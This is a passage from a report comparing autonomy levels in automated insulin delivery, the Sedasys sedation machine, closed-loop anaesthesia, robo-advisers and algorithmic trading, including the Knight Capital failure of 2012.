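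Trials in type 2 diabetes have also tested full automation. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial of 26 adults on dialysis, who had their glucose in the target range 52.8% of the time with a fully closed-loop system and 37.7% with conventional insulin therapy. The one episode of severe hypoglycemia during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

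Some users already treat hybrid systems as fully automated. Medtronic's *Study showed MiniMed™ 780G system achieved ADA-recommended time-in-range goals* (2026) analysed data from 369,467 users of a hybrid pump at JDRF Step 4, whose label requires meal announcements. About one in seven had at least ten days without a bolus, when the pump worked as if it were at Step 5. On those days, users with the recommended settings had glucose in range 76.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the others. However, the company analysed its own product, and people who choose the recommended settings may differ in other ways.

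Other designs fall between the two steps. With a feature from Medtrum (2026), the user announces only the type of meal, such as breakfast or a snack, and the system calculates the insulin dose.

The term "fully closed-loop" is disputed. Lal and colleagues found that some people use it for systems without meal announcements, some for systems without any user input, and others only for systems without human oversight. A new consensus definition still allows users some choice. In HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026), Brynn Marks of Breakthrough T1D says the goal is to relieve people of the burden of announcements, although some may still want to give a bolus for meals. CamAPS HX needs no meal announcements but has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions that increase or decrease insulin delivery, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop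 insulin delivery in adolescents*. Users can therefore still override a system that no longer needs their routine input.

### Parts from different makers

The FDA has separate categories for the three parts of the loop. A sensor can be an integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM), a pump can be an alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump, and an algorithm can be an interoperable automated glycemic controller (iAGC). These categories let companies combine compatible parts from different makers.

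For example, Medtronic (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its SmartGuard algorithm as an iAGC and its MiniMed 780G as an ACE pump for type 2 diabetes, which allowed their use with an Abbott sensor. Tidepool Loop, an algorithm that originated among the open-source users, also received clearance under this framework. Beta Bionics (2026) received clearance for a new pump, Mint, while the FDA was still reviewing its next dosing algorithm. The company plans to offer the algorithm on both Mint and its older iLet pump.

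These categories are not autonomy levels, and a sensor or pump has no JDRF step by itself. For example, Tandem's t:slim X2 pump is at JDRF Step 2 with the company's Basal-IQ software and at Step 4 with Control-IQ. The step applies to the combination of sensor, pump and algorithm and depends mainly on the algorithm, much as an SAE level applies to a feature and not to the car. But an SAE level also reflects what one manufacturer designed the feature to do. When three companies supply the parts, the algorithm's maker can state which decisions the algorithm automates, but the algorithm's performance depends on a sensor and a pump that other companies built.

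In MiniMed's *New Study Showed Consistent Glycemic Outcomes Across Sensors* (2026), 24 adults used the 780G for six weeks with each of two sensors. Their glucose was in range 79.1% of the time with one sensor and 80.6% with the other, so the two worked about equally well. The company concluded that the algorithm, not the sensor, mainly determines outcomes, but the trial cannot support that conclusion because it used the same algorithm throughout.

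### The patient as fallback

A system's JDRF step depends on which insulin decisions it makes. Unlike the SAE levels, the road map does not define who supervises the system, which in practice is the patient. Lal and colleagues list what users have to manage at each stage of automation. Users have to deal with equipment failure at every stage, including the last, where they otherwise need to attend to the system only every few days. A clinician may adjust the settings at an appointment but, unlike an anaesthetist during closed-loop anaesthesia, is not there if the tubing blocks.

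A higher JDRF step therefore does not always mean a higher SAE level. A JDRF Step 1 pump intervenes only in an emergency and leaves ordinary dosing to the user, so it resembles automatic emergency braking, which SAE places at Level 0. A hybrid system overnight is closer to SAE Level 3, since it doses and monitors by itself but needs the user when something fails. At JDRF Step 5, the user no longer has to announce meals, which matters a great deal to them, but the system would still be equivalent to SAE Level 3 because the user remains the fallback.

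SAE regards falling asleep at Level 3 as misuse, but an insulin system has to work while its user sleeps. It therefore needs an alarm to wake whoever is supposed to take over.

The remaining duties may also become harder to remember, which is a weakness of SAE Level 3 too. Users who no longer announce meals still have to tell the system about exercise or illness, which Lal and colleagues note is easy to forget because these events are less frequent than meals.

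An insulin pump cannot safely stop the way a car can stop on the hard shoulder, because a person who gets no insulin can develop ketoacidosis. The closest equivalent to a minimal risk condition is the preset basal rate, which the 640G resumes after a suspension. A pump can also return to this rate if it loses its sensor signal, since the algorithm then has no readings to act on. The user gets the same treatment as without automation, but this is only a temporary fallback, because the preset rate does not respond if glucose is already falling and does not help if the insulin is not reaching the body.

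### How well the order worked

JDRF used the pathway as its strategic funding plan, according to *Artifical Pancreas*, a 2013 conference abstract. diaTribe's *The AP Workshop* reports that Aaron Kowalski, then JDRF's director of research, repeatedly urged developers not to let perfection get in the way of progress. Patients could benefit from a pump that stopped delivering insulin when glucose was low long before anyone could automate insulin dosing for meals.

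The order of the steps also made sense for safety. At the first two steps, the system can only withhold insulin, and only for a limited time, so a false sensor reading does limited harm. From JDRF Step 3, it can give extra insulin, and a false reading could cause dangerously low blood glucose. Developers could therefore gain experience with sensors and algorithms before relying on them to add insulin.

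The artificial pancreas developed more slowly than JDRF had hoped. The Gray Sheet's *Artificial Pancreas Support Grows, But 2011 Target Date May Be Optimistic* reports an early hope that one would reach the market by 2011, but the first hybrid system did not do so until 2016.

Products did not strictly follow the steps either. Animas, a Johnson & Johnson company, developed a JDRF Step 3 device and planned a pivotal trial, according to JDRF's *More Than One Way to Close the Loop*. But Medtronic went from predictive suspension to a hybrid system in a year, and hybrid systems took over Step 3's task of preventing highs and lows. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, Tandem released Basal-IQ, a Step 2 product, in 2018. The first Step 4 product had come out two years earlier. A simpler system can still suit some users when a more automated one is available.

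Full automation also existed decades before the road map. The Biostator, a bedside machine that went on sale in 1977, measured glucose in blood drawn from a vein and delivered insulin or sugar directly into another. This avoided the delay under the skin, but the patient had a line in each arm, and hospitals used the machine mainly for research. The STG-55, a later Japanese machine, works similarly and is used around the time of surgery for at most three days. Like SAE Level 4 airport shuttles, these machines achieved a high level of automation early by working under very restricted conditions.

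JDRF Step 6 does not really belong in the sequence, because it adds a drug instead of transferring another decision. By 1963, Arnold Kadish had tested a two-pump system on a volunteer, with insulin in one pump and glucose or glucagon in the other. More recently, researchers have combined insulin with pramlintide, a synthetic version of another pancreatic hormone, while users still gave simple meal announcements. Such a system has the second hormone of Step 6 without the full automation of Step 5. Adding glucagon seems to help, since a 2017 meta-analysis that Templer cites found that users spent more time in range with two hormones than with insulin alone. The main barrier has been that liquid glucagon is unstable, and researchers in some studies had to replace the cartridge every eight hours.

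By 2015 Kowalski was more concerned with whether people would use the systems than with the order of the technical steps. He wrote in *Pathway to Artificial Pancreas Systems Revisited* (Kowalski, 2015) that the road map needed updating and that wide adoption was much less certain than technical feasibility. Experience with the first hybrid system, the 670G, soon gave this view some support. In a study of everyday use that Templer describes, 33% of users had stopped using its automatic mode within 12 months, most often because of sensor problems, difficulty obtaining supplies or fear of hypoglycaemia.

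## Automated sedation, anaesthesia and ventilation

Unlike insulin pumps, machines that sedate patients or support their breathing usually operate with staff nearby, but the staff have much less time to correct a mistake. Too much propofol, a common intravenous anaesthetic, can stop a patient's breathing within minutes. Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon business, partly automated propofol delivery. The FDA rejected it in 2010 but approved it in 2013, and the company withdrew it in 2016.

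### What Sedasys could do by itself

Sedasys sedated adults during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. Its target was minimal to moderate sedation, in which the patient can still respond. American endoscopy teams normally used midazolam and an opioid for this, which a nurse gave under the gastroenterologist's direction. Propofol wears off faster, but its American label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Sedasys was meant to let endoscopy teams without that training use propofol.

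According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the machine measured oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing, exhaled carbon dioxide and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was responsive by sounding a prompt and vibrating a handset that the patient had to squeeze.

A clinician entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a loading dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then started the infusion. At 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, an 80 kg patient would receive 4 mg a minute. The clinician could increase the rate, but only once every three minutes and by an amount that depended on the patient's responsiveness. For brief discomfort, a button gave an extra 0.25 mg per kilogram. The same patient would receive 20 mg in about 16 seconds, as much as the infusion would deliver in five minutes.

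| Event | What the machine did with the propofol | What the clinician did |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning, such as oxygen saturation of 92% | Suspended it, then resumed at a lower rate once the warning cleared | Assessed the patient |
| Breathing stopped, or oxygen was dangerously low | Stopped it | Treated the patient and restarted the drug by hand |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Nothing | Decided whether to stop it |
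| Sedation too light | Nothing | Increased the rate or gave an extra dose |

Sedasys could reduce or stop the sedative by itself, but only a clinician could deepen the sedation. Insulin pumps that can only suspend delivery automatically have the same limit, which reduces the harm a false reading can cause. Sedasys could, however, increase oxygen by itself, raising the flow from 2 litres a minute to 8 and then 12 as the patient's oxygen saturation fell.

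The machine's limits on automatic dosing were stricter than its limits on clinicians. A clinician could give an extra dose even during an alarm for stopped breathing, and the machine would only display a warning. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 267 of 347 colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol.

### The trial and the first refusal

In 2007, eight centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. NEJM Clinician noted that the trial was industry-funded and open-label, so staff knew which method they were using. The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long each patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%.

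| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time (minutes) | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Physicians' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

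The difference in the main outcome was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two centres had much higher scores than the rest in both groups, and the colonoscopy result held when the FDA excluded those centres.

Over-sedation in the trial delayed approval of Sedasys. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five of the 504 others (1.0%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.08). But the machine was supposed to prevent over-sedation, and endoscopy teams had little training in managing it.

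An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. But the FDA's device centre found the application not approvable in February 2010 and formally denied it that October. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of an appeal hearing, sets out the dispute. Five Sedasys patients had slipped into general anaesthesia, compared with one in the other group. The centre called the over-sedation a "serious safety signal" and thought only people trained in general anaesthesia should use the machine. Ethicon replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or had a drop in oxygen. It proposed a training programme, which the centre rejected because no study had tested it.

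Ethicon and the centre also disagreed about the control group. Ethicon had compared Sedasys with the drugs it would replace, whereas the centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by trained anaesthesia staff. Ethicon's comparison is more useful for a patient who would otherwise get midazolam. But it changed both the drug and how it was given, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from automation. The faster recovery, for instance, may be due entirely to propofol.

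The hearing never took place. In December 2011 Ethicon dropped its appeal after the FDA agreed to review the denial, according to FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011).

### Approval with an anaesthetist on site

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease (classes I and II of the American Society of Anesthesiologists). A team member trained in how propofol affects the heart and breathing had to monitor the patient and manage the sedation, and could take no part in the procedure. An anaesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available. The main trial had not required one, so the approved arrangement needed more staff than the trial's.

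On the day of approval, Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) announced that the machine reduced the risks associated with over-sedation. The FDA's summary lists more frequent deeper-than-intended sedation as the machine's main risk. Both statements can be true, because patients on Sedasys had less trouble with low oxygen but more of them became too deeply sedated.

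Two further studies could have removed the requirement for an anaesthesia professional. The first would have followed 866 patients to see whether trained users responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would have kept the requirement in place. The second would have enrolled 7,430 patients and counted how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient, with at most one rescue allowed. The FDA lists both studies as terminated.

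A feature can be classed as SAE Level 3 without evidence that its user will respond to an alert. The FDA wanted the alarm study to provide such evidence for Sedasys before it would let endoscopy teams work without a more highly trained person in the building as a second fallback.

### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys went on sale in October 2014 and failed in March 2016, according to *Case study*, a summary by NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science and engineering. *Case study* attributes the failure to a lack of market demand, and cites opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for.

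Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that the society campaigned against the machine but backed down once the FDA had limited it to routine procedures. The society's former president Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who had chaired its committee on Sedasys, told Gapinski (2016) that he was disappointed by the withdrawal. Opposition may well have influenced the conditions of approval, but the trial had also given the FDA independent reasons to impose them.

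Money is a better explanation. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 a case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional, but hospitals did not necessarily keep the difference. An insurer typically paid one bundled fee for the procedure, including sedation equipment and drugs, and a separate fee to any anaesthesia professional who took part. Replacing that person with Sedasys saved the insurer the separate fee, while the hospital had to pay for the machine's disposable parts out of the same bundled fee. Using Sedasys for 1,000 procedures would cost the hospital $150,000 to $200,000, on top of up to $200,000 for the machine.

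Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient. After finding that it raised the cost per case and took longer to set up, the hospital kept it for patients who were hard to sedate by the usual method.

The staffing condition probably made this worse for separate endoscopy clinics, which might have to hire someone and lose the saving. Hospitals with operating theatres already have anaesthesia staff on site. The FDA's approval defined "immediately available" as on site to respond to an emergency, but Apfelbaum said it was still unclear whether that meant in the room, within a few minutes or somewhere in the institution. William Landess, who directed anaesthesia services at a South Carolina hospital group, suspected that fear of lawsuits also put facilities off.

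Another explanation is that the sedation was too light. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned before the launch that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might raise costs. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, attribute the machine's failure partly to its limit of moderate sedation and partly to software that could lower the dose but never raise it. They also thought its dosing schedule was too slow for short upper endoscopies. Procedures in two early studies averaged less than seven minutes, so a three-minute wait between dose increases was a significant delay.

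The physicians in the main trial were much more satisfied with Sedasys than with the usual drugs. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures, and its head of gastroenterology, Andrew Ross, reported greater efficiency and more satisfied patients. Light sedation may have put off hospitals that were used to deep sedation, but the machine was evidently still usable.

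Ethicon said it withdrew the system to invest in faster-growing businesses and denied that safety played a part. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists a Class 1 recall, the most serious kind, that began in May 2015. The recall is a reason for some caution about the denial, but Gapinski also reports disappointing sales and that Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its device business.

A later study suggests that automation was not essential to the benefit. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2021), in *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation*, adapted the computer-assisted method so that nurses could run the infusion themselves. They compared 3,331 low-risk patients with earlier patients at the same centre.

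| | Nurse-run propofol | Computer-assisted propofol | Midazolam and fentanyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,331 | 3,603 | 3,809 |
| Average recovery time (minutes) | 24.8 | 31.7 | 52.4 |
| Patients who needed mask ventilation | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The comparison is not randomised, and the team may have become better at propofol sedation over the years. Still, if nurses can get similar results with a pump and a protocol, a hospital has little reason to buy a machine that costs more and cannot increase the dose.

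### How closed-loop anaesthesia works

Stopping the drug is a safe default during a colonoscopy because the patient becomes more alert, but during major surgery it might wake the patient. A controller for general anaesthesia therefore has to be able to raise the dose as well as lower it.

Anaesthetists in many countries outside the United States already use target-controlled infusion, a partly automated method. The anaesthetist sets a target drug concentration in the blood or brain, and the pump calculates the infusion rate from a model that uses the patient's age, weight, height and sex. Mahmoud and Mason classify this as open-loop because the pump receives no measurement of the patient's response. The anaesthetist has to watch the patient and adjust the target.

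A closed loop adds a measurement of the drug's effect on the patient. For unconsciousness, electrodes on the forehead usually record the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor converts it into an index, such as the bispectral index, which runs from 0 to 100. A fully awake person scores close to 100, and the usual range for general anaesthesia is 40 to 60. The controller compares the index with a target and adjusts the propofol infusion.

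One common way to calculate the adjustment is the proportional-integral-derivative formula, which some insulin pumps also use:

u(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂∫e(t)dt + K₃ de(t)/dt

Here u is the infusion rate and e is the error, the index minus its target. A positive error means the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

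Suppose the target is 50, the constants are 0.3, 0.02 and 0.5, and the controller updates once a minute. At the first reading the index is 60 and rising by 2 points a minute, and the accumulated error is 200, mostly from when the patient was still falling asleep.

| | First reading | One minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 60 | 55 |
| Error | 10 | 5 |
| Accumulated error | 200 | 205 |
| Change in error per minute | +2 | −5 |
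| Present error × 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Accumulated error × 0.02 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Change in error × 0.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Infusion rate (mg a minute) | 8.0 | 3.1 |

At the second reading, the patient is still too lightly anaesthetised, but the controller cuts the infusion by more than half because the index is falling quickly. Some of the propofol has yet to take full effect, so keeping the higher rate could overshoot the target. If the index then settled at 50, the first and third terms would be zero, but the accumulated-error term would keep the infusion running at about 4 mg a minute. Without that term, the infusion would stop as soon as the patient reached the target.

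Muscle activity or electrical equipment can distort the index, and a falsely high reading would make the controller give more propofol to a patient who already had enough. Sedasys did not carry this risk because it never raised the dose by itself.

### What keeping to a target can show

A natural test of such a controller is how much of the time it keeps the index within range, but a patient benefits only if a steadier index also means a faster recovery, fewer complications or less risk of waking during surgery. The advisory panel was similarly concerned that the low-oxygen score in the Sedasys trial was a proxy for the harm that matters to patients, although low oxygen is at least directly dangerous.

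Mahmoud and Mason list more precise dosing, lower drug use, steadier blood pressure and faster recovery among the possible advantages of closed loops over open ones, but give no trial figures. They also note that researchers have used separate controllers for pain relief, muscle relaxation, blood pressure and fluids, as well as for unconsciousness. An anaesthetist manages all of these together. If blood pressure falls, for example, the right response could be less propofol, more fluid or another drug, and a controller that receives only the brain index cannot determine which is needed.

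### Drug loops, ventilators and the Festor levels

Festor and colleagues place closed-loop drug dosing at Festor Level 2, because an anaesthetist sets the target, supervises continuously and can take over at any moment. They place ventilators that automate weaning at Festor Level 3, where nobody has to watch continuously. Weaning is the gradual withdrawal of mechanical support as patients recover the ability to breathe on their own. Their example is Dräger's SmartCare/PS, which adapts the support to the patient to speed up weaning.

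The difference matches where the machines are used and has little to do with how they work. An anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout an operation whether or not a controller runs the infusion. The same controller would move to Level 3, with no change to its software, if an intensive care unit used it overnight with a nurse who also looked after other patients. Festor and colleagues accept this in principle, since they say a level makes sense only for a particular task and environment.

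A ventilator can also go without constant supervision more safely than a propofol pump because it can restore support within a few breaths if it withdraws it too early, whereas a pump cannot remove a drug it has already given. Festor and colleagues allow some delay in the human response at Level 3, provided the delay is acceptable for the application. A patient who is slowly tiring usually leaves clinicians more time to respond than one who has stopped breathing.

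Level 3 describes only part of how the ventilator is used. The ventilator may adjust its support by itself for hours, but clinicians still decide when to remove the breathing tube. For that decision, it is closer to Festor Level 1, where a human decides with advice from software.

Festor and colleagues also use a second test, in which autonomy arises when a system is not working directly to a precise human specification. An automated weaning protocol follows a specification that people wrote in advance, so by this test it is no more autonomous than a drug loop with a set target, although it ranks a level higher on the scale.

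Sedasys would be at Festor Level 2, because one member of the team had to watch the patient throughout. A closed-loop system for general anaesthesia is at the same level, although it can increase the dose and Sedasys could not. The level reflects the supervision both require but not the limit on dosing, which matters more to a patient if a sensor fails. The FDA's term for Sedasys, "semi-autonomous", is no more specific, but the approval also specified the maximum starting rate, which patients could be sedated, what training was required and who had to be in the building.

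## Robo-advice and algorithmic trading

The FDA let Sedasys give propofol only within set limits and with people nearby who could stop it. Financial firms control automated trading in much the same way, but no scale of autonomy in finance has the standing of SAE's J3016. The proposals come from academics, a venture investor and a consultant, not a standards body.

### Scales for financial software

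An early example, AdviserVoice's *Are we there yet?* (2016), divided digital financial advice into four levels by analogy with driverless cars. It argued for strict limits because very different services were all called "robo" advice.

Two later scales are detailed enough to compare. Roos, in *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Finance*, adopts SAE's six levels to predict how financial technology will develop. He works for Core, a venture fund that invests in automated finance, and several of his examples are companies the fund owns a stake in. *SoK* (2026), a review of security threats to AI agents that handle money, uses four levels to identify the agents that create new kinds of risk, which are those in the top two.

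| Level | Roos scale | SoK scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything, with better tools such as a budgeting app | Agent recommends; people take every action |
| 1 | Software automates simple, repetitive tasks, including passive investing | Agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits; people approve exceptions |
| 2 | Software evaluates and recommends; people stay closely involved | Agent carries out a broad range of transactions within policy limits; people review periodically |
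| 3 | Software approves loans and makes investment decisions under human oversight | Agent manages a portfolio or operation; people set only goals and constraints |
| 4 | Software makes any decision outside a small set of cases that regulators define | None |
| 5 | People have no practical reason to intervene | None |

The Roos scale mostly ranks software by sophistication, although SAE says its levels do not do this. Roos puts the robo-advisers Betterment and Wealthfront at Level 1, even though they trade for clients without asking. Much of the software at Level 2 only makes recommendations. A company could therefore move up a level and have less authority over its customers' money.

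*CoPilot-Finance* proposes five levels of autonomy for investment advice, from passively displaying information to conditional full autonomy. The software would change level depending on the complexity of the decision, the human adviser's experience and the market risk. Each level therefore applies to a single decision, unlike an SAE level, which applies to a product.

The consultant Ross Dawson (2024) grades the role of algorithms by asset type, from high in liquid markets with plenty of data to low where a deal depends on negotiation. Grading by asset type is close to specifying an operational design domain, which the Roos and SoK scales both lack. Other researchers have abandoned a single scale. CFA Institute (2025) published a classification of investment agents that rates autonomy, function, learning capability and governance separately.

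### Who decides in a robo-adviser

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses algorithms to choose and manage a portfolio. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) distinguishes these services from platforms where customers pick their own trades or copy another investor's.

Suppose a client has £20,000 to invest for retirement and the service classes her as a medium-risk investor.

| Stage | Client | Software | Firm |
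|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | States her goals, finances and tolerance for losses | Collects the answers | Chooses the questions |
| Risk profile | Accepts the result or changes her answers | Scores her as medium risk | Sets the scoring rules |
| Portfolio | Agrees to the mandate | Puts 60% in shares and 40% in bonds | Chooses the funds and the mix for each profile |
| Rebalancing | Does nothing, but may change the mandate or withdraw | Trades when the share of either drifts more than five percentage points | Sets the threshold |

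A robo-advice client has £12,000 in shares and £8,000 in bonds, a 60:40 split. If her shares rise by 25% and her bonds stay flat, she has £15,000 in shares and £8,000 in bonds. Shares now make up 65.2% of the total, so the software sells £1,200 of them and buys bonds to restore the split. Nobody approves the trade, but it follows from decisions that the client and the firm made earlier.

In *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems*, Rühr, Streich and colleagues found that most providers invest only in funds that people have selected beforehand. They also found that the degree of automation depends on how often a decision comes up, how urgent it is and how accurate the algorithms are. Rebalancing comes up often, whereas a firm can take weeks to choose its list of funds.

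Their taxonomy separates automation from delegation at each stage. A service that calculates the £1,200 trade and waits for the client to approve it is highly automated, but she has delegated little. A client who hands her savings to a human fund manager has delegated a great deal without any automation. In *Can I Control My Robo-Advisor?*, Rühr, Berger and Hess kept the same distinction in an experiment that varied automation and user control. The Roos and SoK scales merge the two. This client's service is at Roos Level 1, but it fits SoK Level 3, the top of that scale, because she sets the goals and approves no individual trade.

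The client's mandate resembles the choice of destination, which SAE leaves to the user and excludes from the dynamic driving task. But an investment firm must ask whether the mandate is good for the client, whereas a taxi firm has no such duty regarding a passenger's destination. *Automation in Investment Advice* (Rinaldo, 2023) examines how robo-advice fits under MiFID II, the European Union's investment rules. These require a firm to assess whether its advice or portfolio suits the client, and the firm keeps that duty when it automates the assessment. Klass and Perelman (2018) place digital advisers within the existing American framework, under which an investment adviser is a fiduciary and must act in the client's interest.

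The questionnaire therefore deserves more scrutiny than the trading. If it wrongly classes a cautious client as a medium-risk investor, the software will keep 60% of her portfolio in shares, even if she loses her job, unless someone asks her the questions again.

With general-purpose chatbots, less autonomy can mean less protection for the user. A chatbot that only discusses investments would be at SoK Level 0, but its user may not be owed a duty of suitability. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools that give general information but no individual recommendation fall outside regulation, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 80% of investors between 18 and 40 with little experience have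 used AI to help with their investments. Only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice.

### From limits to an exchange halt

Robo-advisers trade occasionally, while a trading algorithm may send thousands of orders a second. A typical order passes through several controls.

1. **Limits.** Before trading starts, the firm decides how large an order may be, how far its price may be from the market and how big a position the firm may build up.
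2. **Order generation.** The algorithm chooses what to send, when, at what price and to which exchange.
3. **Pre-trade checks.** Separate software compares the order with the limits and blocks it if it exceeds one.
4. **Kill switch.** A person or a program at the firm cuts the algorithm off from the market and cancels its outstanding orders.
5. **Exchange halt.** The exchange suspends trading in a share, or in the whole market, after a sharp price movement.

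Requiring a human to approve each order would slow trading to human speed. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that trading systems already run without moment-by-moment intervention. It considers even an automated layer for reasoning about unusual situations, such as a crash, unlikely because trading is too fast. Much therefore depends on numerical limits, which require no reasoning.

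An investor sets the strategy, a broker can block the investor's orders, and an exchange can halt trading for everyone. In the United States, a market access rule adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in November 2010 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule applies even when customers direct the trading themselves, and the broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

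### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how an error in one program cost the firm more than $460 million.

The program, called SMARS, was a router that received a "parent" order from another part of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counter that signalled to the function when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function.

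The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server, which began sending child orders and had no way to detect when to stop. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

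| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Second check of the installation | Knight did not require one, and nobody noticed the missed server |
| Error messages | Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, but they did not usually read such messages |
| Cap on prices more than 9.5% from the best quote | It did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening |
| $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders |
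| Risk monitor | It showed positions only after the trades, with delays, and neither displayed the limits nor raised an alert |
| Kill switch | Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it misbehaved |
| Exchange halt | No halt ended the episode; the orders went on until Knight stopped them |

Knight's senior staff were watching and saw a large position building up in the account at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. Knight left its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on them too.

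Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes. If they grew evenly, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at the account's existing $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in the first second. A block at that figure might often have interrupted ordinary business, but even a $1 billion limit would have stopped the orders after about seven minutes. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

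Exchange halts are a poor substitute for a firm's own limits because they respond to the price of a share, and a faulty program can build up a very large position across many stocks without moving most of their prices far. Knight's program did this across 154 stocks. The SEC found that in 37 of them, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight was still at risk after the orders stopped. A car parked on the hard shoulder has reached a minimal risk condition, but Knight held billions of dollars in positions whose value changed with market prices. A kill switch stops an algorithm from trading, but someone has to deal with the positions it has already taken.

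Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### One level for one morning

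No single level describes Knight that day. SMARS executed a broad range of orders without individual approval, as at SoK Level 2, but that level assumes policy limits, and the relevant limit could not block orders. Staff were checking the risk monitor, which resembles Festor Level 2, where a human checks continually and can take over, but they had no quick way to do so. The 97 e-mails slightly resemble the request for help at Festor Level 3, but Knight had not designed them as alerts or told anyone to respond.

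SAE's rule that a level reflects a system's design gives a more consistent answer, but not a more useful one. By analogy, the router had the same level on 31 July, when it worked, as on 1 August, and the eighth server had the same level as the other seven. Connecting the $2 million limit to the router could have prevented most of the loss, but it would not have changed the router's level on any of these scales.

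In trading, most of the authority that people still have consists of a firm's risk limits and its power to stop the software. An autonomy level that omits these controls can still be a reasonable description of the software, but it cannot show who is in charge.

### How much autonomy firms report

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and FCA report based on survey responses from 118 firms, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. It also describes 24% "of those" as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions and people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. If "those" refers to the 55%, about 13% of all uses were semi-autonomous.

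These percentages weight all uses equally, though the firms rated only 16% of them as having a high impact on the business ("high materiality"). Human oversight may also be weaker than the categories imply, since 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

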